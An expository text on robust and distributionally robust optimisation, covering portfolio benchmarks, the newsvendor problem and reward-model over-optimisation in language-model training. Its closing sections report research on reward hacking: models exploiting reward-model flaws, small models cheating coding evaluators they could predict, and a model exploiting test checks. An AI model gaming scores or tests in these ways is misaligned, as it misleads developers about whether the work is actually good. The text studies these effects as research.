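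*The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) includes examples of this. It is a replication that tests the same strategies with data up to 2023 and deducts trading costs of 0.5%. The table below shows monthly Sharpe ratios. The middle column is Kan and Zhou's "three-fund" rule, which, like the robust portfolio, mixes the mean-variance and minimum-variance portfolios, but chooses the proportions differently.

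| Dataset | Mean-variance | Mixture | Minimum-variance | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US sectors | 0.140 | 0.164 | 0.184 | 0.219 |
| US industries | 0.065 | 0.066 | 0.214 | 0.221 |
| Country indices | 0.044 | 0.064 | 0.148 | 0.092 |
| Market and two factors | 0.124 | 0.138 | 0.067 | 0.152 |
| US stock portfolios and market | 0.263 | 0.301 | 0.299 | 0.189 |
| US stock portfolios and four factors | 0.422 | 0.467 | −0.334 | 0.194 |

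The mixture beat both of its parts in the last three datasets. The minimum-variance portfolio, which the robust portfolio approaches as protection increases, beat the unprotected one in four of the six datasets. In the last dataset, though, it made a heavy loss, while the unprotected portfolio had the second-best result in the row. That dataset contains factor portfolios, which buy one group of shares and sell another. The minimum-variance portfolio probably put most of its money into these because of their low variance, despite their low returns.

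Equal weights came first in only three of the six rows. Gelmini and Uberti found more strategies that beat equal weights than the original study did, and attribute this to more volatile markets, but no strategy won consistently. Some of the wins depend on the performance measure. On the last dataset, the mean-variance portfolio had more than twice the Sharpe ratio of equal weights but a lower certainty-equivalent return, 0.34% a month against 0.80%, because its positions were so large.

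Recent tests of explicitly robust portfolios have also had mixed results. Akkaya and colleagues report preliminary out-of-sample tests on stock-market data in which the ellipsoid could improve risk-adjusted performance. Their model includes a fixed penalty for each share held, so robustness can change which shares the investor buys. By their formulas, a larger κ makes an additional share more likely to be worth its penalty. *Robust MCVaR Portfolio Optimization with Ellipsoidal Support and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Space-based Uncertainty* (2025) covers six national stock indices over 144 rolling windows. In one comparison, a robust portfolio of 15 shares earned more than both the nominal portfolio and the benchmark, but this advantage did not hold across all six indices.

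### Choosing the size of the set

*Certified High-Dimensional Wasserstein Robust Portfolio Optimization* (2026) examines how the size of the set affects performance, using DRO on ten artificial assets. As in the 150-share problem, the assets with higher average returns are also riskier. The smallest sets performed about as well out of sample as no protection. With larger sets, performance rose to a peak and then fell as the portfolio became too cautious. More data generally helped, but made little difference once the set was large, because the assets' worst possible returns then mostly determined the portfolio.

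In a simulation the researcher can see where the peak is, but an investor has to choose the set's size beforehand. The obvious method, making the set large enough to contain the true means with 95% probability, can be far too cautious. With 11 assets and 120 months of data, it gives κ = 0.40. The highest Sharpe ratio in the US sectors dataset, which has 11 assets, was 0.385 even with hindsight. An investor who estimated that ratio and could hold cash would buy no shares. The set is so large because it covers errors in all 11 means at once, in whatever combination is worst for the portfolio.

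Two other methods are meant to give a smaller set. The 2025 Merton paper describes one for the penalised mean-variance model, which uses the smallest set that makes the truly optimal portfolio a plausible solution, rather than one that covers every plausible distribution. The other method tests different set sizes on held-back data and uses the size that performs best. *Distributional Portfolio Optimization (DPO)* (2026) compares this method with basing the size on a Bayesian estimate of the remaining uncertainty. The two performed about equally well in a test on monthly share returns, and the Bayesian version needed no held-back data.

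Reporting only the best of many sizes would overstate what robustness achieves, as it probably did with the budgets in the Italian power study. The same bias can affect the wider search for rules that beat equal weights. Li's *Sample Selection Bias and 1/N* therefore compares equal weights with 13 rules that earlier papers had reported as better, and combines results from many datasets so that a few favourable ones matter less.

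## Setting stock levels from past demand data

The effect of an uncertainty set's size is easier to follow with one decision than with a portfolio of many assets. In the *newsvendor problem*, a seller orders x units before knowing the demand Y. Each unit costs c and sells for r if a customer wants it, and leftover units are worthless, like yesterday's newspapers. The profit is

$$f(x,Y) = r\min(x,Y) - cx.$$

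The true objective is the expected profit under the real distribution of demand. The seller knows only n past demands, so the proxy is the average profit that an order would have earned on them. The *empirical optimum* is the order that maximises this average. (Many papers call this method sample average approximation, or SAA.)

### Past profits and future profits

One more unit costs c and brings in r if demand is high enough to sell it. The seller should therefore raise the order as long as the share of past demands above the current order is greater than c/r.

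Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, simulate a seller with r = 30 and c = 2. Demand comes from an exponential distribution with mean 10 on 70% of occasions, and from one with mean 100 on the rest. The best order is 150 units, which leaves a 1 in 15 chance of running out. A seller with only ten past demands orders as much as the largest of them, because just below that level a tenth of the demands are still higher, and a tenth is more than 1/15. Numerical integration gives these averages over many samples of ten:

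| Order | Average profit |
|---|---|
| Best order, on new demand | 609 |
| Empirical optimum, on the ten past demands | 761 |
| Empirical optimum, on new demand | 503 |

Philpott (2022), in *Distributionally robust sample average approximation*, calls this gap between past and future profits "post decision disappointment". It is the optimizer's curse with a continuous range of options, because the order quantity with the highest average past profit ranks first partly by luck. Here the disappointment is 258, of which 106 is regret.

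### Distributions near the data

As in some of the portfolio models, the seller can use distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) to guard against errors in the probability distribution. The data suggest a distribution $P_n$ that gives each past demand a probability of 1/n. The uncertainty set U contains distributions Q close to $P_n$, and the seller solves

$$\max_x \; \min_{Q \in U} \; E_Q[f(x,Y)].$$

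There are two common ways to measure closeness. A *divergence* compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcomes. If Q gives past demand i the probability $q_i$, its divergence from $P_n$ is

$$D(Q, P_n) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \phi(nq_i),$$

where φ is a convex function with its minimum of zero at 1. The choice φ(z) = z log z − z + 1 gives the KL divergence. A divergence set built this way only reweights past demands, so a seller who has never seen demand above 300 gets no protection against a demand of 400.

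The *Wasserstein distance* is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. Shifting a tenth of the probability from a demand of 100 to a demand of 120 takes 2 units of work. A Wasserstein set can therefore include distributions that give probability to demands that have never occurred.

DRO's main guarantee concerns the forecast. If U contains the true distribution with 95% probability, the true expected profit is at least the worst-case value with at least that probability. The empirical optimum has good guarantees as the data grow without limit, but typically not for a finite sample. Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus (2014) designed a form of DRO to provide finite-sample guarantees in *Robust Sample Average Approximation*. If U contains only distributions that reweight past demands, it can never contain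 a continuous distribution. But Lam (2021) explains in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization* that the worst-case value can still be a valid bound in large samples if the set has the right size.

### From the worst case to the variance

Instead of a hard limit on Q, Gotoh and colleagues put a penalty on its divergence:

$$\max_x \; \min_Q \; \Big\{ E_Q[f(x,Y)] + \frac{1}{\delta} D(Q, P_n) \Big\}.$$

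When δ is close to zero, the penalty keeps Q close to the empirical distribution, so the solution is close to the empirical optimum. A larger δ penalises deviations less, which makes the decision more cautious.

For a small δ, the inner minimisation has a simple answer. Fix an order, and let $f_i$ be its profit on past demand i, with mean $\bar f$ and variance V. Write $q_i = (1+u_i)/n$, where the $u_i$ add up to zero. Scale φ so that φ″(1) = 1, which makes φ(1 + u) roughly u²/2. The problem becomes

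$$\min_u \;\; \bar f + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_i (f_i - \bar f) + \frac{1}{2\delta n}\sum_i u_i^2.$$

(Subtracting $\bar f$ inside the sum changes nothing, since the $u_i$ add up to zero.) Setting the derivative to zero gives $u_i = -\delta(f_i - \bar f)$, so the worst distribution moves probability from good outcomes to bad ones in proportion to their distance from the mean. The first sum then contributes −δV and the penalty adds back δV/2, which leaves

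$$\bar f - \frac{\delta}{2} V.$$

Suppose an order earned 80 on half of past days and 120 on the other half, and δ = 0.01. The worst distribution gives the bad days a probability of 0.6, which lowers expected profit from 100 to 96. Adding the penalty of 2 brings the total to 98. The formula gives the same answer, since 100 − 0.005 × 400 = 98.

A hard limit of ε on the divergence instead gives $\bar f - \sqrt{2\varepsilon V}$, which penalises the standard deviation. The ellipsoid of uncertain mean returns led to a penalty of the same form in the investor's problem.

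### Why a little robustness is cheap

Suppose that a decision x between 0 and 6 has a mean reward of 100 − x² and a sensitivity to model errors of 60 − 10x. A planner who subtracts δ times the sensitivity maximises

$$100 - x^2 - \delta(60 - 10x),$$

and the solution is x = 5δ.

| δ | x | Loss in mean reward | Fall in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 25 |
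| 1 | 5 | 25 | 50 |

Going from δ = 0.1 to δ = 1 increases the protection tenfold and the loss in the mean a hundredfold. The mean is flat at its maximum, x = 0, so a small move away from there barely lowers it. The sensitivity falls by 10 for every unit of x from the start.

The same argument works for any smooth problem in which variance still has a slope at the point where the mean is highest. Let h be the curvature of the mean at its maximum and v the slope of the variance there. Moving the decision by d changes the penalised objective by about

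$$-\tfrac{h}{2}d^2 - \tfrac{\delta}{2}vd.$$

The best d is −δv/(2h). The mean then falls by δ²v²/(8h) and the variance by δv²/(2h), so the mean falls by δ/4 per unit of variance removed.

Gotoh and colleagues proved that this pattern also holds on new data when the reward is smooth and strictly concave. A small δ reduces the variance of the out-of-sample reward by an amount proportional to δ, while the deliberate shift in the decision lowers the mean by an amount proportional to δ². The mean also changes by an amount of order δ/n, which can be a gain or a loss.

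### Optima at corners

A linear program usually has its optimum at a corner, where the objective isn't flat. If the mean in the example becomes 100 − 4x and the sensitivity stays the same, the planner maximises 100 − 4x − δ(60 − 10x). Below δ = 0.4 the best choice is still x = 0. Above 0.4 it jumps to x = 6, which lowers the mean by 24 and the sensitivity by 60. Each unit of sensitivity removed, including the first, lowers the mean by 0.4. The 150-share portfolio made a similar jump when all the money moved to the safest share.

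When the constraints are uncertain, however, the price of robustness grows in proportion to the margin from the start, so a flat objective doesn't explain why the price was low in PILOT4.

The newsvendor's average profit on past data also has corners, one at each past demand. The corners are slight when there are many past demands, and the expected profit is smooth if the true demand distribution is continuous. The theorem is therefore a reasonable guide, even though the newsvendor's profit doesn't meet its conditions exactly.

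With a Wasserstein set, the order quantity can still jump as the set grows. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025) show in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* that the penalty from a small Wasserstein set is the same for every order between the smallest and largest past demands. The order therefore stays at the empirical optimum over a large range of set sizes, then jumps outside the range of past demands. They conclude that this type of set may be a poor choice for stock problems.

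### Choosing δ by resampling

A seller who knew the true distribution could plot the mean and variance of profit for each δ and pick a point on the curve. Gotoh and colleagues estimate the curve with the *bootstrap*, a method that uses the original data as a stand-in for the true distribution:

1. Draw n values at random from the n past demands, with repeats allowed.
2. Find the robust order for each δ on a grid, using only the drawn values.
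3. Calculate the mean and variance of each order's profit on the original data.
4. Repeat many times and average the results for each δ, adding to the variance any variation in the mean from one draw to the next.

The planner then chooses a δ beyond which further cuts in variance would make the mean much worse. This takes some judgement, since the method doesn't specify how much worse a mean to accept for a given cut in variance. In the newsvendor simulation, with samples of 10, 30 and 50 demands, the estimated curve came closer in shape to the real one as the sample grew. A seller with only ten past demands is therefore the most exposed to errors and also has the least reliable curve for choosing δ.

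Their second example is a portfolio of ten American industries, based on 50 months of returns from 1968 to 1972. According to the bootstrap, setting δ = 3 reduced the variance of the investor's utility by 42% and its mean by only 0.07%. The utility of a return R is $-e^{-R}$, which is always close to −1 because monthly returns are small fractions, so a 0.07% fall in mean utility is equivalent to losing about 0.07 percentage points of return a month, or 0.8 points a year. Some investors would gladly accept that loss for a 42% cut in variance, but others would not.

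The method of choosing δ also matters a lot in this example. Maximising the estimated mean would give δ = 0, because every positive δ lowered it. Using a set that contains the true distribution with 90%, 95% or 99% probability would give δ = 55, 58 or 63. Gotoh and colleagues preferred a value between 2 and 5. They tested the portfolios on three later 50-month periods, and in each a larger δ gave a lower mean and a lower variance. The portfolios from the 90–99% sets had little variance, but using them substantially reduced expected utility.

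In the third example, a statistical model classifies breast tumours from ten measurements, and the reward is the log-likelihood, which measures how well the model's predicted probabilities fit the diagnoses. A little robustness (δ = 0.2) raised the estimated mean reward by 1.1% and reduced the variance by 33%. At δ = 0.4, the mean was about the same as without robustness, and the variance was almost 40% lower.

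### Limits on improving the average

Robustness improved the true objective in the tumour example, but Lam proved that it generally cannot do so with plenty of data, at least in smooth problems.

The argument is easiest to follow with a single decision. The empirical optimum misses the best decision by a random error e, which averages roughly zero and has a typical size of 1/√n. Robustness adds a deliberate shift λK, where λ measures the amount of robustness and K its direction. Near the optimum, regret is h/2 times the squared distance from the best decision:

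$$\frac{h}{2}(e + \lambda K)^2 = \frac{h}{2}e^2 + h\lambda K e + \frac{h}{2}\lambda^2K^2.$$

The term in e² is the regret without robustness. The term in λ² is always positive, so it raises average regret. The middle term averages zero but makes regret more variable. Anyone who dislikes both high and unpredictable regret should therefore prefer the empirical optimum. Lam's theorem covers any amount of robustness that shrinks to zero as the data grow. It applies to smooth divergence sets, a common type of Wasserstein set and the penalties that statisticians add to regressions.

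A gain is still possible in the smaller terms that this formula leaves out. If λ is proportional to $1/n$, average regret can fall by order $1/n^2$, but the middle term then fluctuates by order $1/n^{1.5}$. With 100 observations and constants of about 1, regret is around 0.01, the gain is around 0.0001 and the fluctuation is around 0.001.

This result is compatible with the large cuts in variance that Gotoh and colleagues found, because the two results concern different kinds of variance. Lam's regret compares *expected* profits, so it varies only because different samples lead to different orders. Most of the variance in the Gotoh results comes from variation in new demand. A cautious order can make future profit more predictable without being closer to the best order.

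The theorem assumes that new data come from the same distribution as the old, and that the sample is large relative to the number of decisions. An investor with 25 assets and ten years of returns is far from meeting the second condition, which is why cutting every holding by 90% could turn an expected loss into a gain.

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2021), in *A Data-Driven Approach to Beating SAA Out-of-Sample*, show that with a finite sample of size n, the change of order δ/n in the out-of-sample mean outweighs the loss of order δ² when δ is small. If this change is positive, a little robustness raises expected profit. If it is negative, a little optimism does, meaning that the seller plans for the best distribution near the data instead of the worst. One of the two can therefore almost always beat the empirical optimum on average. But the gain disappears as n grows, and the optimistic decision is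 always more sensitive to model errors than the empirical optimum.

### When robustness raises expected profit

Anderson and Philpott (2021) worked out when DRO helps in problems with quadratic costs in *Improving sample average approximation using distributional robustness*. In general, the loss from the bias DRO adds must be smaller than the gain from making the decision vary less between samples. Philpott, Keehan and Anderson (2022) also present this general condition in *SDDP and Model Predictive Control*.

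Take a firm that makes x units at a total cost of x²/2 and sells them at an uncertain price z. Its profit is zx − x²/2, so the best output equals the mean price μ, and the empirical optimum is the average past price $\bar z$. The uncertainty set contains every reweighting of the past prices whose probabilities differ from the original ones by at most δ in total. For small δ, the worst case moves a probability of δ/2 from the highest past price to the lowest. If R is the gap between those two prices, the robust output is $\bar z - \delta R/2$. Regret is half the squared distance from μ, so robustness reduces expected regret by

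$$\frac{1}{2}E\big[(\bar z - \mu)^2\big] - \frac{1}{2}E\Big[\big(\bar z - \tfrac{\delta R}{2} - \mu\big)^2\Big] = \frac{\delta}{2}\,\text{cov}(\bar z, R) - \frac{\delta^2}{8}E[R^2].$$

If prices have a symmetric distribution, the average and the range are uncorrelated, so the first term is zero and robustness loses money at every δ. If prices have a long right tail, an occasional very high price raises both the average and the range, so the covariance is positive. A small δ then helps, because the robust firm produces less in the samples where an outlier has made the average too high.

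The gain can be large in tiny samples, but it soon fades. For exponentially distributed prices, the formula gives these reductions in expected regret at the best δ:

| Past prices | Reduction in expected regret |
|---|---|
| 2 | 25% |
| 10 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.9% |

A real firm would gain less, since it would have to guess the best δ.

The newsvendor with ten past demands is in a similar position, because its demand also has a long right tail. If the seller is cautious and always orders a quarter less than the largest past demand, average profit on the past data falls by more than 40, which is the price of robustness. But expected profit on new demand rises from 503 to about 517, so ordering that last quarter was over-optimisation.

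Philpott also describes a much larger gain, from a set so wide that the robust decision depends only on the smallest and largest observations. The task is to estimate the centre of a distribution, with a loss of half the squared error, and the robust estimate is the midpoint of those two observations. For 100 observations drawn from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, this estimate has about 94% less expected regret than the average. Lam's theorem does not apply, because the set stays wide however much data there is. The result depends on the sharp ends of the uniform distribution, which make the midpoint a precise estimate. With a long-tailed distribution, a single outlier could move the midpoint far from the centre.

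### Choosing which spread to reduce

If robustness seldom improves the average by much, its main benefit has to be lower sensitivity to errors in the model. The 2025 paper by Gotoh and colleagues points out that work on DRO rarely measures this benefit. They propose *worst-case sensitivity*, the rate at which a decision's worst-case expected cost rises as the uncertainty set starts to grow from nothing. For small sets, DRO is a trade-off between expected cost and this quantity, which depends on the type of set:

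| Type of uncertainty set | Worst-case sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Smooth divergence | A multiple of the standard deviation of costs |
| Limit on the total change in probabilities | Half the gap between the highest and lowest costs |
| Limit on how far any one probability can rise | Average cost minus the lowest cost |
| Mixture of the data and their worst outcomes | Average of the worst costs minus the overall average |
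| Wasserstein | The steepest rise in cost as an outcome changes |

The choice of uncertainty set can determine whether robust optimisation raises or lowers the order. In one of their examples, a seller buys units at 2, sells them at 10 and pays a penalty of 4 for each unit of unmet demand. Most of the 100 simulated demands are small, but a few are very large. The empirical optimum is 24 units. A smooth divergence set raises the order to 44, because the highest costs come from large unmet demand. A limit on how far any one probability can rise lowers the order to 18. This narrows the gap between the average and lowest costs, but makes the highest costs higher. Measured by standard deviation, the order of 18 is less robust than the empirical optimum of 24.

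They recommend looking first at the costs of the unprotected decision. If the danger is a long tail of high costs, the planner should choose an uncertainty set whose sensitivity measure includes that tail, then plot expected cost against sensitivity to choose the set's size.

In this example, a moderate divergence set lowers expected profit by 2.9, from 13.2 to 10.3, and the standard deviation of profit by about 15, from 149 to 134. Percentages make the price of robustness look misleadingly high, because the average profit is tiny next to its spread. Expected profit falls by 22%, while sensitivity falls by 10%, from 211 to 190. (The paper gives the second figure as 7.7%, which does not match its own numbers.) Further protection is a much worse bargain, since raising the order to 44 lowers expected profit by another 7.0 and the standard deviation by only about 3 more.

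When protection is this expensive, changing the problem may work better than enlarging the set. Gotoh and colleagues let the seller buy the right to return unsold units for 0.75 each. The contract pays out when demand is low and an order of 44 leaves a lot of unsold stock. It lowers the sensitivity of that order from 186 to 178 without reducing expected profit, provided the supplier charges only the contract's average payout, though a real supplier would probably charge more.

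## Training a language model on a learned reward

The newsvendor had to estimate demand but knew the formula for turning sales into profit. Developers of language models have no formula for their objective, because nobody can write down exactly what makes an answer good. They train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the second model rates highly. The objective is therefore itself an estimate, fitted to a limited sample of human judgements.

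### From comparisons to scores

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Developers start with a model that has learned to imitate good example answers. They show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which one each person prefers, since comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. In the survey's running example, the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is, and the person prefers an answer naming Cyril Ramaphosa to one naming Jacob Zuma.

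A *reward model* turns these comparisons into scores. It is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, r(y), for each answer y to a given prompt. Training fits the scores to the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers y to y′ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$\Pr(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}.$$

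An answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises the chance to 88%. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes none of these probabilities, so the comparisons determine only relative scores.

### The penalised objective

A *policy*, written π, is the rule by which a model assigns probabilities to its possible answers. The *reference policy* π0 is the model before reward training. The *KL divergence* measures how far the trained policy has moved from it:

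$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it becomes large when π often gives answers that π0 rarely gave. Developers usually maximise the average score minus a penalty on this divergence:

$$\max_\pi \; E_\pi[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The KL coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty, so a larger β means less movement. (The penalty is itself a form of robustness, because it has the same effect as guarding against a set of altered rewards.)

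This problem has an exact solution. Define a policy $\pi_\beta$ by

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives, for any policy π,

$$E_\pi[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta).$$

Only the last term depends on π. It is never positive and is zero only when π equals $\pi_\beta$. The best policy is therefore proportional to $\pi_0\exp(r/\beta)$. It multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, calls this exponential tilting and points out that it can amplify errors in the reward.

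Reinforcement learning approaches this optimum through many small updates to the model. A simpler method, *best-of-n sampling*, leaves the model unchanged. It generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The resulting KL divergence is about log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.8 for n = 16.

### Three answers

Suppose a model has three possible answers to a prompt. The reward model scores the two common ones correctly but badly overrates a rare one:

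| Answer | Probability under π0 | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.49 | 1 | 1 |
| Mediocre | 0.49 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Worthless but overrated | 0.02 | 2 | 0 |

Applying the formula for the best policy at different values of β gives these averages:

| β | Probability of the overrated answer | KL divergence | Proxy average | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 0 | 0.775 | 0.735 |
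| 2 | 4% | 0.01 | 0.826 | 0.753 |
| 1 | 6% | 0.06 | 0.888 | 0.759 |
| 0.5 | 18% | 0.34 | 1.070 | 0.709 |
| 0.25 | 66% | 2.07 | 1.642 | 0.317 |

Training raises the true average by moving probability from the mediocre answer to the good one, and lowers it by moving probability to the overrated answer. At first the improvement is larger, because the overrated answer is so rare that even tripling its probability does little harm. But training multiplies the ratio of the overrated answer's probability to the good answer's by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 at β = 1 and 55 at β = 0.25. The true average peaks near β = 1.05, and any smaller β is over-optimisation.

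A developer who sees only the proxy average would keep lowering β. Choosing β = 1 instead of 0.25 lowers the proxy average by 0.75, which is the price of robustness, and raises the true average by 0.44. Raising β further to 2 lowers the proxy average by another 0.06 and also slightly lowers the true average.

### Measuring over-optimisation with a gold reward

In practice the true column is missing, and filling it in with human judgements at every stage of training would be very expensive. Most later work builds on an experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which replaced the human judges with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters. This model's scores, called the *gold reward*, stand in for the true objective. The model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and Gao and colleagues used most of these labels to train smaller proxy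 reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded the gold reward throughout.

The gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}$ as the measure of distance, two simple curves fitted the gain in gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

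where RL stands for reinforcement learning, and a and b take different values in each curve. The coefficient a sets the initial gain and b the strength of the decline. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

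Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000. Its predictions held when they tested it at up to n = 60,000.

Larger proxies over-optimised less. In reinforcement learning, a hardly changed with the size of the reward model, while b fell steadily as the model grew. Small reductions in b can matter a great deal. If a is 1, lowering b from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to one of 106 and raises the gold reward there from 1.8 to 3.1. (These values of a and b are only illustrative.)

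More data also helped, but reward models of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The size of the language model mattered less than expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues found that adding an explicit KL penalty did not raise the gold reward at any given KL divergence, so it worked much like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so a safe limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other.

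Their formula suggests that collecting fresh comparisons during training should help. If developers cover the distance d in k equal stages and train a new reward model before each, the total gain is

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k),$$

which is higher than the gain from a single stage by $b\,d\log k$. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up.

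*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train directly on comparisons, so over-optimisation occurs even without a separate reward model. The paper uses GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard.

The set-up leaves out human labelling error, because the gold model's labels match the gold reward perfectly. People sometimes prefer an answer that only looks right, so a policy could keep improving according to their stated preferences after it has started to get worse at giving them what they want.

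### Kinds of Goodhart effect

The same falling curve can have different causes, and some are harder to protect against than others. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart is the optimizer's curse. When the goal and the noise are both normally distributed, the expected true value follows the shrinkage formula, so it rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore conclude that their falling curves must come from another kind of noise or another Goodhart effect. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the errors have a sufficiently heavy tail, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the top-scoring options, so another kind of noise can be enough to make the true value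 fall. An uncertainty set can represent noise easily, as in the robust rule for noisy estimates.

Extremal effects arise when optimisation reaches options unlike those used to check the proxy. The proxy may be a simplification that works only within the observed range, or the relationship between the proxy and the goal may change. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that underestimates wind speeds above its design limit. Gao and colleagues suggest that if longer answers were better throughout the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They expect extremal effects to be the main reason the gold reward falls.

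*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that fits this explanation. Across four language models and 15 datasets, answers that exploited the reward model were consistently outliers in its internal representation, far from the reference model's answers.

An uncertainty set has to widen with distance from the data to cover extremal errors. An ellipsoid can do this. Suppose an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features, and the true weights lie in an ellipsoid around their estimates. By the same argument as for uncertain share returns, the worst-case score is the estimated score minus a penalty, which is larger for answers whose features are unlike those in the training data. But the set contains only weighted sums of these features. If length is the only feature, and quality rises with length and then falls, the true objective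 is not in the set.

In causal Goodhart, acting on the measure breaks its link with the goal. Long answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it informative. Each answer has a fixed true value, so an uncertainty set could include an objective that does not reward length, but finding that objective is difficult. Reward models fitted to resampled versions of the same comparisons would probably all reward length, because length would correlate with quality in every sample.

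Adversarial effects require somebody else with their own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant repeat, with some doubt, a story that the authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed the snakes. If a planner can list the possible responses to each decision, the uncertainty set can include the worst of them. But the true objective here depends on what others do after they learn the rule, and somebody who knows which errors the planner guards against can look for one the planner missed.

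In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to use adversarial strategies. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) finds a possible first step towards such strategies in small open models working on coding tasks. Visible cheating appeared only in models that could predict what the evaluator would accept. Llama 3 8B was the best at predicting this but cheated less often than the other instruction-tuned models, so the ability did not determine how much a model cheated.

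### Where matters stand in 2026

Researchers now usually call this behaviour *reward hacking*, where a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring rather than by doing the task well. Reward models still have such flaws. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models of 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on pairs containing a good answer and one designed to exploit the scoring. The models scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of pairs on average, but each had at least one weak category. In the hedge stripping category, one model scored the good answer higher only 21% of the time, well below chance. The 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several much smaller ones in most categories, so the benefit of size that Gao and colleagues measured within one family of models does not hold between families.

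A newer experiment addresses a question that the 2022 study left open, namely how far a policy should move for a given amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, start with an upper limit on what reward training can achieve. Suppose true rewards under the reference policy are normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ. With β = 1 and the function t(R − μ) in place of the score, the identity for the penalised objective implies

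$$t\,E_\pi[R - \mu] \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) + \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}.$$

Dividing by t and choosing the t that gives the tightest bound shows that a policy with a KL divergence of K can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This explains why the gold reward at first rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

The amount of data sets a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the policy knows nothing about the quality of the others. If a share p of answers is relevant to any given prompt, the gain cannot exceed that from picking the best of about 2pM random draws. Together, the two limits give

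$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The KL divergence that developers allow should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Moving further from the reference policy brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation. More data has rapidly diminishing returns. With p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the data limit by only 37%.

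The formula describes a curve that levels off without falling. In the construction that comes close to the limit, the proxy is the posterior mean of the true reward and therefore has no optimizer's curse. Real reward models lack this property, so their curves can fall.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a new one, and used no human judgements. For the smallest proxy, the peak gold reward followed the square root of log M almost exactly (R² = 0.992), though log M itself fitted nearly as well (0.990). For the larger proxies, the square root fitted better by a clearer margin.

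Many current models also train on automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests, which is a proxy for whether the code is correct. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a comparison in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited the checks in 0.6% of cases and a version with further reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%. It treats this as suggestive evidence about one model family and warns against combining rates from different tests.

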